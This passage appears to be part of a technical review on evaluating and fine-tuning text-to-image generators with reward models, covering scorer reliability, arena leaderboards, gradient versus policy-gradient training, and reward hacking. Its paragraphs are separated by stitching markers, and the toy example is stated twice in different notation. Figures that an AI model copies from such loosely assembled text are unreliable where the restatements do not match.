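PickScore also did less well in a larger test. Kirstain and colleagues calculated Elo ratings for 45 generator settings from 14,000 choices that users had made between images, then repeated the calculation with each scorer's choices. The correlation with the ratings from users' choices was 0.790 for PickScore, 0.670 for HPS (the predecessor of HPSv2), 0.492 for ImageReward and 0.313 for CLIP. PickScore had an advantage because it had been trained on other choices made in the same app.

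In its best result, ImageReward ranked Xu and colleagues' six generators in the same order as human raters did, while CLIP's ranking had a correlation of 0.60 with the human one. But the raters were the researchers themselves, and they compared each generator's best image out of ten, whereas ImageReward's figures were averages over 1,000 unselected images. Last place was also easy to get right. CogView2 won only 74 comparisons, while the next-weakest generator won 340, and even FID ranked CogView2 last. Ranking such different generators correctly doesn't show that a scorer can distinguish two slightly different versions of one generator, which alignment papers usually need it to do.

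A vision-language model can also stand in for the rater and compare the two images directly. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge in Bai and colleagues' tests, matched human choices on 74.4% of MMRB2 pairs. Suppose it is equally likely to be wrong whichever generator people prefer. A human win rate of 57% then shrinks to

$$0.744 \times 57\% + 0.256 \times 43\% = 53.4\%$$

Detecting this smaller advantage takes about 1,700 comparisons instead of 400, which is practical with an automated judge. Extra comparisons don't help if the judge favours one generator's style or the image in a particular position. Showing each pair in both orders controls for position. To detect a preference for a style, researchers still need human judgments on some of the pairs.

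### Judging a generator by its training score

When a generator is trained to raise PickScore, a higher PickScore shows only that the optimisation worked. The correlations above come from generators that weren't trained to raise the score in question, so they may not hold for one that was.

Training directly on preference pairs doesn't remove the problem, because the test may use a scorer fitted to the same pairs. Li and colleagues trained DMPO on Pick-a-Pic, which is also the source of PickScore's training data. The table shows how often each scorer scored DMPO's image higher than the one from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ordinary fine-tuning.

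| Test prompts | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 67.2% | 50.6% | 50.2% |
| HPSv2 | 67.3% | 47.5% | 53.5% |
| PartiPrompts | 64.6% | 51.3% | 56.0% |

DMPO wins about two-thirds of comparisons under PickScore, but its win rates under the other scorers are much closer to 50%, and in several cells the two generators are nearly tied. Reporting only PickScore would give a very different impression. PickScore and DMPO were both trained on Pick-a-Pic, but that can't fully explain the gap, because Li and colleagues' other methods used the same data. On SDXL with Pick-a-Pic prompts, the pattern reverses, and DMPO beats Diffusion-DPO in only 51.5% of comparisons under PickScore but 67.0% under HPSv2.

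Adding scorers helps only if their errors differ. Mannering and colleagues used an image editor to change 40 facial attributes, one at a time, in 100 portraits. Of the 40 attributes, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score in four of the five preference models they tested: 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. For the fifth, ImageReward, the correlation was 0.30. A generator that trains on HPSv2.1 and learns to draw prettier faces will therefore tend to get a higher PickScore too, even if nothing else has improved.

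Reward models' bias toward attractive faces can outweigh a large difference between generators. Mannering and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) to generate an attractive face and GPT-Image-2 (2026) to generate an unattractive one with the same structure. ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all scored the Stable Diffusion image higher, despite its visible flaws.

A human study is a better check, but it isn't completely independent. The scorers give attractive faces higher scores because they learned from human preferences, and new raters are likely to share those preferences.

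### How arenas turn votes into ratings

Public arenas collect far more human judgments than a research group can. According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor types a prompt, sees the output of two anonymous models, and votes before learning the models' names. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) calls this kind of evaluation the closest proxy for user satisfaction.

The original Elo system updates the ratings after every vote. If $R_a$ and $R_b$ are the two ratings, generator $a$'s expected chance of winning and its new rating are

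$$P_a = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_b-R_a)/400}}, \qquad R_a \leftarrow R_a + K(S_a - P_a)$$

where $S_a$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. With $K = 64$ and two generators rated 1500, the winner rises to 1532 and the loser falls to 1468. A gap of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%, and 400 points means odds of ten to one.

Recent votes influence such a rating more, so the same votes in a different order would produce a different rating. Kirstain and colleagues dealt with this by shuffling their 14,000 choices 50 times. Many arenas instead fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once, so the order doesn't matter. *SciArena* (2025), an arena for scientific questions, handles ties by duplicating every vote and then counting half of the tied votes as wins for each side. Either system can compare two generators that were never paired, as long as they have faced common opponents. *Arena-Rank*,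 the software that Arena released under its former name, LMArena, also calculates confidence intervals and reweights the votes so that models with few comparisons are treated fairly.

The fit can include other features that sway voters. People tend to prefer longer and more heavily formatted text, so some text arenas add a term for the difference in style $s$:

$$\log\frac{P(a \succ b)}{P(b \succ a)} = \theta_a - \theta_b + \gamma\,(s_a - s_b)$$

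The strengths $\theta$ then describe how the models would compare if their answers had the same style. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), this has been the default view of Arena's text leaderboard since May 2025. The same method could correct an image leaderboard for vivid colours or attractive faces, but someone would have to decide which of these features are distractions and which make a picture better.

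### The arenas in late 2026

By 29 November 2026, Arena (2026) had 953,510 votes on 88 generators in its art category. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst led with a rating of 1,422, four points above GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst at its medium setting. Another Arena text-to-image ranking, dated eight days earlier and based on 642,524 votes, had the two in the opposite order, one point apart. The top two are effectively tied, since a four-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 50.6%, and it would take about 59,000 direct comparisons to distinguish that from 50% with 80% power.

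Vote totals can also hide how unevenly votes are spread across generators. In December 2025, the overall board of LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) had 3.85 million votes on 37 generators. One had 649,795 votes and an interval of ±3 points, while another had 5,388 votes and an interval of ±8. These intervals cover chance variation but not bias, and they may be too narrow if a few people cast many of the votes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that Arena's data on language models doesn't identify voters, so one person may appear many times.

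Artificial Analysis has about 1,900 to 21,500 samples for each of its 165 generators, and most of its ratings have intervals of ±7 to ±13 points. These ratings are useful for judging the size of the gains in alignment papers. SDXL is rated 222 points above Stable Diffusion 1.5, which corresponds to a win rate of 78%. An alignment method that wins 57% of comparisons with the original generator has gained 49 points, less than a quarter of that gap. FLUX.1-dev, the strongest base generator in many recent experiments, is 354 points below the current leader.

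The same improvement can look bigger in one arena than in another. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports that the new generator scores 79 points higher than MAI-Image-2.5 on Arena, which corresponds to a win rate of 61%. On Artificial Analysis, the gap is 45 points, or 56%. Differences in prompts, voters and generator settings could all contribute.

Two arenas disagree more widely about the generator Qwen-Image. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes results from AI Arena, a public platform built by the Qwen team, where Qwen-Image scored more than 30 points above GPT Image 1 at its high setting. Artificial Analysis has it 122 points below. The Qwen team tried to be fair by leaving out prompts that called for Chinese text, which most competitors couldn't render reliably. But the disagreement is a reason to prefer independent arenas, or at least to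 check several.

Unsuitable prompts add noise. Arena found that about 15% of prompts in its image arena didn't properly ask for an image, and some requested a written résumé or a video. If votes on those prompts are random, a generator that wins 70% of the time on suitable prompts wins only $0.85 \times 70\% + 0.15 \times 50\% = 67\%$ overall, and its lead shrinks from 147 to 123 points. When Arena filtered out the unsuitable prompts, strong generators did rise and weak ones fell.

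Attractive faces can distort a leaderboard. Mannering and colleagues used their participants' rankings to simulate Elo contests between attractive AI-generated faces and less attractive photographs of real people. The generated faces finished 124 Elo points ahead. When the photographs showed the more attractive faces, the photographs led by only 12. These leads aren't directly comparable, because the gap in attractiveness was 34 points on a 100-point scale in the first contest and only 10 in the second. Participants may also have found some generated faces unattractive because of visible flaws. The size of the effect is uncertain, but a comparison between real photographs confirms its direction.

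Arena earns money by selling evaluations to companies, including the laboratories whose models it ranks. These commercial interests don't necessarily bias its rankings, but they affect how the arena is used. Arena also tests models before their release and shares some of its visitors' feedback with developers. One 2026 project used five million Arena votes to train a reward model. A generator trained on that reward is optimized for the tastes of Arena's voters, and the same public judges it if it then enters the arena. Its rating will be a good guide to what those voters like, but other people, with other prompts, may see less of an improvement.

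## Does access to the reward gradient make better image generators?

Supporters of backpropagation expect the gradient of a reward model to make training faster and images better. Liang and colleagues, who developed LeapAlign, argue that flow matching models often train faster and more stably with this gradient than with policy gradients. The other two approaches don't use the reward gradient, and each has its own drawbacks.

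| | Training on pairs | Black-box reinforcement learning | Backpropagation through the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal needed | Which of two images is better | A score for each image | A score and its gradient |
| New images during training | None in the standard version | Many for each prompt | Yes, but usually far fewer |
| Extra memory | A frozen copy of the generator | Every intermediate image, or only finished images in DiffusionNFT | The scorer, the decoder and the activations of each step that receives a gradient |
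| Main computing cost | Running two networks on both images of each pair | Sampling and scoring large groups | Sampling, then a backward pass through the scorer and a few steps |
| Usable rewards | People's choices, or any score that can rank two images | Anything that returns a number | Smooth functions, including most reward models |

Using the reward gradient can greatly reduce training compute. On FLUX.1-dev, Shen and colleagues spent 480 GPU-hours on DanceGRPO, a policy-gradient method similar to Flow-GRPO, but only 16 on ReFL and 24 on DRaFT-LV, which both use the reward gradient. All three were trained on HPSv2.1, and their final scores on it were within 0.002 of one another. DiffusionNFT, by Zheng and colleagues, also ignores the reward gradient but is far more efficient than DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO.

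### Why the gradient should help

A toy example shows where the saving comes from. Suppose an image is a single number $x = m + z$, where $z$ is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward is $-(x-1)^2$, and training can change only $m$, which starts at 0. The expected reward is $-(m-1)^2 - 1$, so its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-2(m-1)$, which equals 2 at the start.

Suppose a generator outputs $x = \mu + z$, where $z$ is standard normal noise and $\mu$ is currently 0, and the reward is $-(x-1)^2$. The gradient of the average reward with respect to $\mu$ is 2, and training has to estimate it from samples. Backpropagation differentiates each sample's reward, which gives $-2(x-1) = 2 - 2z$. The score-function estimator used in policy gradients instead multiplies each reward by $z$. Subtracting the average reward, −2, from each reward first makes this estimate less noisy.

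| Estimate | Formula | Mean | Variance | Samples for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | $2-2z$ | 2 | 4 | 100 |
| Score function | $-(z-1)^2 z$ | 2 | 30 | 750 |
| Score function with average subtracted | $\big(2-(z-1)^2\big)z$ | 2 | 18 | 450 |

All three are right on average, but the policy gradient needs 4.5 times as many samples as backpropagation even after the subtraction.

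The gap widens when the image has more values. Suppose it has $d$ independent values, each with its own mean and the same reward as before, and the total reward is the sum of these rewards. The backpropagated estimate for one mean still has variance 4, because the other values don't affect that derivative. The score-function estimate has variance $18 + 6(d-1)$, because it multiplies the noise in one value by a total reward that includes the noise in all the others. With 100 values, the variance is 612. This formula doesn't apply directly to a real generator, where each weight affects many pixels, but using one score for a whole picture has the same weakness.

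The example favours backpropagation because it uses a smooth reward and a single step. Over many steps, the gradient can grow too large to be useful, and methods that backpropagate through only some of the steps do not compute the exact gradient.

Low variance also doesn't help if the reward is wrong. Suppose people like $x = 0.5$ best, so their true reward is $-(x-0.5)^2$. At $m = 0$, raising the mean increases both rewards. At $m = 0.8$, the learned reward's gradient is 0.4, but the true reward's is −0.6. Every further step raises the learned reward and makes the images worse. More samples or a better estimator would only make the estimate of the misleading 0.4 more precise.

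### Which methods reach a high score

In *DanceGRPO*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared their method with at least one method from each route on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained separately on HPSv2.1 and on CLIP's measure of how well an image matches its prompt, then tested each generator on the score used to train it.

| Reward | Original | DPO | DDPO | ReFL | DanceGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
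| HPSv2.1 | 0.239 | 0.241 | 0.297 | 0.357 | 0.365 |
| CLIP | 0.363 | 0.367 | 0.381 | 0.418 | 0.421 |

ReFL, the only method here that uses the reward gradient, easily beats DDPO but scores slightly below DanceGRPO. The two policy-gradient methods, DDPO and DanceGRPO, differ far more from each other than DanceGRPO does from ReFL. These results suggest that a well-designed black-box method can score as high as one that uses the gradient, though the table doesn't show how much compute each method needed.

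Kang and colleagues' December 2025 paper on SQDF also examined how the images changed as the score rose. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDPO, DRaFT, ReFL and SQDF, using an aesthetic scorer on 45 animal prompts and, separately, HPSv2 on a larger set. For the aesthetic scorer, they followed each method until its average reached 8.0, up from 5.46 for the original generator. DRaFT and ReFL, as noted earlier, reached high scores but lost prompt alignment and variety. DDPO trained for as long as SQDF but scored well below the gradient methods, and its variety still dropped quickly. Access to the gradient therefore helped raise the score, but training with or without it did not by itself keep the images varied.

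Kang and colleagues added a KL penalty to DDPO and DRaFT, trying three strengths for each, but SQDF still gave mostly better combinations of reward, prompt alignment and variety. They did not test ReFL with a penalty. Three strengths is a small search, and the useful ranges differed widely: 0.03 to 0.04 for DRaFT, 0.2 to 0.4 for DDPO and 2 to 4 for SQDF. The comparison had no human raters.

Another of their experiments treated the aesthetic scorer as a black box and allowed only 15,360 evaluations. A policy gradient method with a KL penalty trained directly on the scores. SQDF and an earlier method, SEIKO, instead fitted a small differentiable network to the scores and used its gradient. The table shows averages over three runs, in which SEIKO and SQDF used the same technique to allow for errors in the fitted network.

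| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient with KL | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| SQDF | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |

When evaluations are scarce, even the gradient of a network fitted to imitate the reward can be useful. Part of the benefit may come from being able to query the network as often as training requires. But how a method applies the gradient evidently matters a great deal. SEIKO and SQDF used the same kind of gradient and reached almost the same aesthetic score, yet their ImageReward scores differed by nearly three points.

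### Replacing the gradient with a difference between two images

The closest thing to a controlled test comes from McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*. Their method makes two images from the same starting noise and adds a little randomness along the way, so that the images differ in detail but mostly share a layout. If $\Delta x$ is the difference between the finished images and $\Delta R$ the difference between their rewards, training bends every step of both paths in the direction

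$$\frac{\Delta R\,\Delta x}{\|\Delta x\|^2}$$

where $\|\Delta x\|^2$ is the average squared difference per value. This direction always points from the worse image towards the better one. In the toy example, images with values 0.4 and 0.6 earn rewards of −0.36 and −0.16. The formula gives $0.2 \times 0.2 / 0.04 = 1$, which is exactly the derivative of the reward halfway between them.

With many pixels, one pair shows only how the reward changes along one direction. For small differences, $\Delta R \approx \nabla R\cdot\Delta x$, so the average of $\Delta R\,\Delta x$ over many pairs is approximately

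$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta x\,\Delta x^{\top}\big]\,\nabla R$$

The matrix in front of the reward gradient describes how the generator's images vary. It keeps the parts of the gradient that correspond to changes the generator already makes and suppresses the rest.

McAllister and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore plus 0.1 times a vision-language reward. This reward ran from 0 to 100 and measured how strongly Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, favoured "yes" over "no" when asked whether the image matched its prompt. Both rewards are differentiable, so they could replace the estimated gradient with the true one without changing the rest of the method. The table gives scores on OneIG-Bench, an automatic test of prompt alignment.

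| Update | After 200 epochs | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 71.06 | 79.56 |
| Flow-GRPO with the new sampler | 76.74 | 82.94 |
| Difference between two images | 82.13 | 84.25 |
| True reward gradient at the finished image | 81.47 | 83.73 |
| True gradient passed back through the sampling steps | 66.69 | 68.78 |

The true gradient gave no improvement. This may be because it includes pixel changes that raise the score but that the generator would never make, while the difference between two of the generator's own images leaves out most of these changes.

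Passing the gradient back through the sampler did far worse, which is evidence against unrestricted backpropagation. This is weaker evidence against DRaFT-LV or LeapAlign, which shorten the chain or damp its unstable parts, because the experiment didn't include them. More than two-thirds of the improvement in the best score over Flow-GRPO came from the new sampler, which works without a reward gradient.

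The finite-difference method also reached a given reward 19 times as fast as Flow-GRPO in GPU time when both used 40 sampling steps, and 5 times as fast when both used 10. Because Flow-GRPO's official software is slow, McAllister and colleagues estimated the times for ideal implementations of both methods, and the finite-difference method was still faster. Much of the speed that people attribute to reward gradients may therefore be possible without them.

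Because the method needs only a pair of images and a preference between them, McAllister and colleagues could leave out the reward model. One of them judged 3,200 pairs of images from the current generator in about four hours, while the generator trained on the answers in 50 rounds. Training directly on a person's choices is the most literal way to handle a reward that can't be differentiated. But the only evidence is sample pictures that show progress over the 50 rounds. No independent raters judged the results, and the generator learned one person's taste.

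### What human raters preferred

The table adds DanceGRPO to the results of Shen and colleagues' human study to cover both reward-based approaches. All the methods trained FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 as the reward.

| Generator | Uses the reward gradient | Realism "excellent" | Aesthetics "excellent" | Overall "excellent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, no further training | – | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
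| DanceGRPO | No | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| ReFL | Yes | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | Yes | 8.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| Direct-Align with SRPO | Yes | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% |

With the ordinary reward, none of the methods beat the original generator overall, whether or not they used the gradient. The differences between DanceGRPO, ReFL and DRaFT-LV are too small to rank them reliably. SRPO did far better, but it changed what the reward measured.

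However, the three standard methods had barely raised the reward they were trained on, HPSv2.1, which went from 0.289 to between 0.296 and 0.298. Xue and colleagues raised it from 0.304 to 0.372 using DanceGRPO on FLUX, and Wang and colleagues, who developed FlowBP, raised it from 0.302 to 0.393 using ReFL. Shen and colleagues' annotators may therefore have compared generators that had learned little from the reward. Longer training might have widened the differences between them, though it could also have made all the images worse.

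### Fresh images

Comparisons with DPO often change two things at once, because DPO usually trains on a fixed set of images while reinforcement learning makes new ones. Liu and colleagues separated these in an appendix to Flow-GRPO. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for human preference and, separately, for the object and position tests in GenEval. Every method generated groups of the same size for each prompt and differed only in how it learned from them:

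- Supervised fine-tuning trained on the best image in the group.
- Reward-weighted regression trained on all the images, with more weight on the better ones.
- DPO treated the best and worst images as the winner and loser.

Each method had an offline version, which always used images from the original generator, and an online version, which switched to a newer copy of the generator every 40 steps. Flow-GRPO beat all of them by a wide margin. Online DPO came second, ahead of offline DPO, so fresh images explain part of the usual gap between DPO and reinforcement learning. Reward-weighted regression didn't improve during training.

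The remaining gap is harder to explain. DPO learned from only two images in each group of 24, while Flow-GRPO could learn from all of them. Liu and colleagues tuned β for online DPO and found that very small values made training collapse, but they don't report a similar search for the other baselines. The pairs also came from scores, so the experiment gives little evidence about DPO's main attraction, learning from people's choices without a scorer. The experiment included no method that backpropagates through the reward.

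### Rewards and tuning

The choice of reward can change a result more than the choice of algorithm. When Xue and colleagues used DanceGRPO to train FLUX with HPSv2.1 alone, its GenEval score dropped from 0.659 to 0.561. When they added CLIP as a second reward, with the same algorithm, the score rose to 0.687. McAllister and colleagues similarly found, with both Flow-GRPO and their own method, that PickScore alone did little for prompt alignment, while adding the vision-language model's reward helped a lot. A comparison that gives one method a better reward therefore can't show that its training algorithm is better.

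Even the same method can give opposite results in different experiments. Wang et al. and Shen et al. each trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 with their own implementation of ReFL. The GenEval score rose from 63.3% to 65.9% in Wang et al.'s experiment and fell from 67.8% to 65.6% in Shen et al.'s. The two groups trained to very different HPSv2.1 scores, and other settings may also have differed. Both changes are about as large as the differences that papers base their rankings on.

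The ranking of gradient methods also depends on the generator. Wang and colleagues found that LeapAlign scored higher than ReFL on HPSv2.1 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev, but slightly lower with the newer FLUX.2-Klein-base (0.4246 against 0.4272).

Combining results from separate papers makes these problems worse. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* warns that the results it lists for GRPO methods come from the original papers and were obtained under different conditions. Some models were trained for the same number of steps as Flow-GRPO, while others were trained until the score stopped rising.

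Greater speed may also bring drawbacks that the reward doesn't measure. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Flow-GRPO, AWM and DiffusionNFT all reached GenEval scores of about 0.95, but the two faster methods, AWM and DiffusionNFT, produced less varied images than Flow-GRPO.

### What developers have used

Reports on released generators describe all three routes. For Stable Diffusion 3, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) used Diffusion-DPO, training small LoRA corrections to their models instead of all the weights. According to the Qwen-Image report, the Qwen team used a larger stage of DPO, then a smaller stage of GRPO to refine the result. According to the Seedream 2.0 report (2025), ByteDance directly maximised the scores from several reward models, as in ReFL.

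These choices show that each approach works well enough for a commercial-scale generator. They are weak evidence about which makes the best images, because developers also consider cost, their existing software and the rewards they have. Leaderboard rankings don't show which approach is better either, because the products also differ in training data and size.

### An experiment that could settle it

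A decisive experiment would start with one modern generator and one set of human preference pairs. Researchers would use the pairs directly for DPO and also fit a reward model to them. They would then train further copies of the generator on that reward model in four ways:

- online DPO, with the reward model choosing the winner and loser
- a black-box method, such as McAllister and colleagues' finite differences
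- the same method with the true reward gradient in place of the estimate
- a shortened form of backpropagation, such as DRaFT-LV or LeapAlign

Comparing the two versions of DPO would show the combined effect of fresh images and the reward model's labels. Comparing the black-box method with its true-gradient version would isolate the effect of the gradient. McAllister and colleagues made this second comparison, but here people would judge the images. Each method would get the same GPU time and number of tuning runs, including runs with several strengths of KL penalty.

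People who hadn't contributed to the training pairs would then compare the images on new prompts. Detecting a true win rate of 55% would take about 780 independent comparisons for each pair of methods. The researchers should compare the generators after equal GPU time and again at equal KL divergence from the original generator. If the gradient-based method does better only at equal GPU time, the gradient saves computing. If it also does better at equal KL divergence, the gradient leads to images that people like better for the same amount of change to the generator. The researchers would need to repeat the experiment with a second, independently built reward model, since a gradient that helps with one reward model may mislead training with another.

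## Why scores rise while images get worse or more alike

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) calls a reward hackable if a generator that maximises it can make images of lower true value than the original generator's. By this definition, hackability depends on the reward and the original generator, not on the training method. Backpropagation follows the reward gradient even where the scorer is wrong, but a reward can also be hackable under policy gradients and DPO, which never use that gradient.

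DDPO, a policy-gradient method, gave an early example in 2023. When its reward was based on a vision-language model's descriptions of the images, pictures of animals drifted towards a cartoon style, although the reward didn't measure style. This is plausibly because drawings of a dolphin on a bike are more common than photographs of one, so a cartoon was the easiest way to get a matching description. Cartoons aren't necessarily worse than photographs, but changes that the reward doesn't measure can also make images worse.

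### Equal accuracy, unequal images

Liu and colleagues ran Flow-GRPO with and without its KL penalty to measure how much the images got worse. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, then tested image quality on DrawBench, a separate and more varied set of prompts. Their quality measures included DeQA, a model that rates visible faults such as distortion and damaged texture.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Result on the training task | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore on DrawBench |
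|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| GenEval | No | 95% | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| GenEval | Yes | 95% | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| Text in the image | No | 93% | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
| Text in the image | Yes | 92% | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 |

The two GenEval generators are equally good at drawing the right objects in the right places, but one of them makes much uglier pictures. GenEval's object detector ignores lighting, texture and most of the background. With no penalty, training can therefore ruin all three without lowering the reward.

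Without the penalty, PickScore training instead produced nearly identical images from different starting noise, even though every score in the table stayed above the original generator's. Liu and colleagues saw this in sample images but did not measure variety. The scores could not detect this because each rates one image at a time, so a hundred copies of an excellent image have the same average score as a hundred different images that are equally good.

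Variety can disappear even if the scorer is right about every image. Suppose the reference model makes two images of the same prompt equally often and their scores differ by 0.1, which few people would notice. The ideal generator makes the better image 1.1 times as often as the other at β = 1, but 22,000 times as often at β = 0.01, where the penalty is much weaker.

### Pref-GRPO: win rates in place of scores

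In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trace some of the reward hacking to how GRPO turns rewards into advantages. When they trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2 with Flow-GRPO, the score kept rising, but image quality collapsed around step 160 and the colours became badly oversaturated. Training on UnifiedReward produced unnaturally dark images.

Wang and colleagues argue that because images made for the same prompt are similar, a pointwise scorer gives them almost the same score, and the group's standard deviation is tiny. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, so a trivial difference in score becomes a large advantage, which they call an illusory advantage. The generator then changes a great deal in response to what may be noise or a quirk of the scorer. HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered than UnifiedReward's, and training with HPSv2 collapsed sooner, as expected if this explanation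 is right.

Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with the results of comparisons. The generator makes eight images for a prompt, all from the same starting noise. UnifiedReward-Think, a vision-language model that reasons before it chooses, then compares them in pairs. With $G$ images, the reward for image $i$ is its win rate:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}(x_i \succ x_j)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the judge prefers image $i$ and 0 otherwise, so an image that wins five of its seven comparisons scores 0.71. The rest of the algorithm is ordinary GRPO. Wang and colleagues expect good images to score near 1 and bad ones near 0, which would give each group a much larger spread than the original scores did.

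The 28 comparisons per group increased the time spent on rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step. Wang and colleagues report a number of requests that matches one comparison per pair, so the judge apparently saw each pair in only one order. When they reversed 10% of the verdicts at random, their main benchmark score fell by only 1.5 points. That test doesn't cover systematic errors, such as a preference for the image in one position.

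The benchmark, UniGenBench, has 600 prompts with one to five specific requirements each. Gemini 2.5 Pro checks which requirements each image meets. The table gives results for FLUX.1-dev.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 59.31 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.81 | 64.85 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
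| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pairwise judge (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 | 70.53 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Pref-GRPO scores highest on every measure, and its biggest gains over UnifiedReward are in rendering text (47.1 against 34.4) and in prompts that need logical reasoning (44.1 against 32.1). Training on HPSv2 made the generator worse at following prompts, even though its ImageReward and aesthetic scores rose, so checking a generator with other scorers can miss this kind of decline.

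One vision-language model supplied the reward and another, Gemini, graded the images, so the two may share preferences that people don't have. To check the grading, Wang and colleagues had five people judge 400 individual requirements. Gemini agreed with the majority on 83% of them, while agreement among the annotators was 92%. GenEval, which relies on an object detector, gives some independent support for the gain in accuracy, but nobody asked people to compare the finished images.

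### What the larger spread can't explain

The argument about variance has a gap, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the spread of the rewards altogether. If every reward in a group is multiplied by ten, the distances from the mean and the standard deviation both grow tenfold, and the advantages stay the same. Consider four groups of four images:

| Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|
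| 0.301, 0.302, 0.303, 0.304 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.301, 0.302, 0.303, 0.310 | −0.85, −0.57, −0.28, 1.70 |

The tightly clustered scores in the first row and the win rates in the third lead to exactly the same update. If anything, win rates guarantee the amplification that Wang and colleagues want to avoid, because the judge has to pick a winner from each pair even if the images are almost indistinguishable. Any consistent ranking of four images produces the advantages in the third row.

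Win rates can still help in two ways. First, they even out the gaps between scores. In the last row, a single image scores far above the others and has an advantage of 1.70, which would fall to 1.34 if the scores were converted to win rates. In a group of eight, an outlier's advantage can reach 2.65 with scores but at most 1.53 with win rates. An image that scores high because of a flaw in the scorer may well be such an outlier, so limiting its influence could slow the hacking.

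The other possibility is that the pairwise judge ranks the images better. An ablation by Wang and colleagues separates these effects. They converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates, which changed the spacing between the images' rewards but not their order. On UniGenBench, this added 0.70 points, about an eighth of Pref-GRPO's total gain over training on the scores. On GenEval, it accounted for about a quarter of the gain. The rest came with the switch to the pairwise judge.

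Wang and colleagues nevertheless think switching to relative comparison is the key to stability, because that change alone greatly reduced the drift towards dark pictures. Their evidence consists of sample images, and limiting outliers could explain the improvement. Comparisons can still be hacked. If a judge slightly prefers the darker image in every pair, the darker images in each group will have higher win rates, and the generator's images will keep getting darker.

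Removing the division by the standard deviation tests the illusory-advantage explanation more directly, because small differences in reward then stay small. Using Flow-GRPO with no KL penalty, He and colleagues compared training with and without the division. The original generator's HPSv3 score was 9.70. After training on text rendering, it fell to 8.32 without the division and 8.11 with it. With GenEval as the reward, it fell to 6.91 and 6.73, respectively. Amplifying small differences therefore seems to account for only a little of the damage in these experiments. It might matter more for preference models, whose scores cluster more closely than those of a program that counts objects or misspelt letters.

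### KL penalties and early stopping

The standard remedy is a KL penalty, and its main drawback is slower training. He et al. measured how well the penalty works and how much it slows training on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with GenEval as the reward. They also tested DiffusionNFT, the alternative to policy-gradient methods that uses only finished images. In the table, variety is the average distance between the features of images made for the same prompt, so higher values mean more variety.

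| Method | Steps | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | – | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Flow-GRPO, no penalty | 2,000 | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| Flow-GRPO, penalty, no division by standard deviation | 2,000 | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| Flow-GRPO with GARDO | 2,000 | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |
| DiffusionNFT, no penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 21.85 | 5.66 | 11.78 |
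| DiffusionNFT, penalty | 400 | 0.72 | 22.54 | 11.51 | 13.87 |
| DiffusionNFT, penalty | 1,200 | 0.90 | 21.96 | 10.04 | 13.70 |
| DiffusionNFT with GARDO | 400 | 0.95 | 22.59 | 12.17 | 14.57 |

With the penalty, Flow-GRPO kept its image quality and variety, but its GenEval score had reached only 0.81 when the unpenalised version was at 0.95. Keeping a generator close to the original may also prevent it from learning to do things the original couldn't. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained on prompts for one to nine objects and tested on prompts for ten. The original generator got the number right 1% of the time. Flow-GRPO reached 28% without a penalty and only 9% with a strong one.

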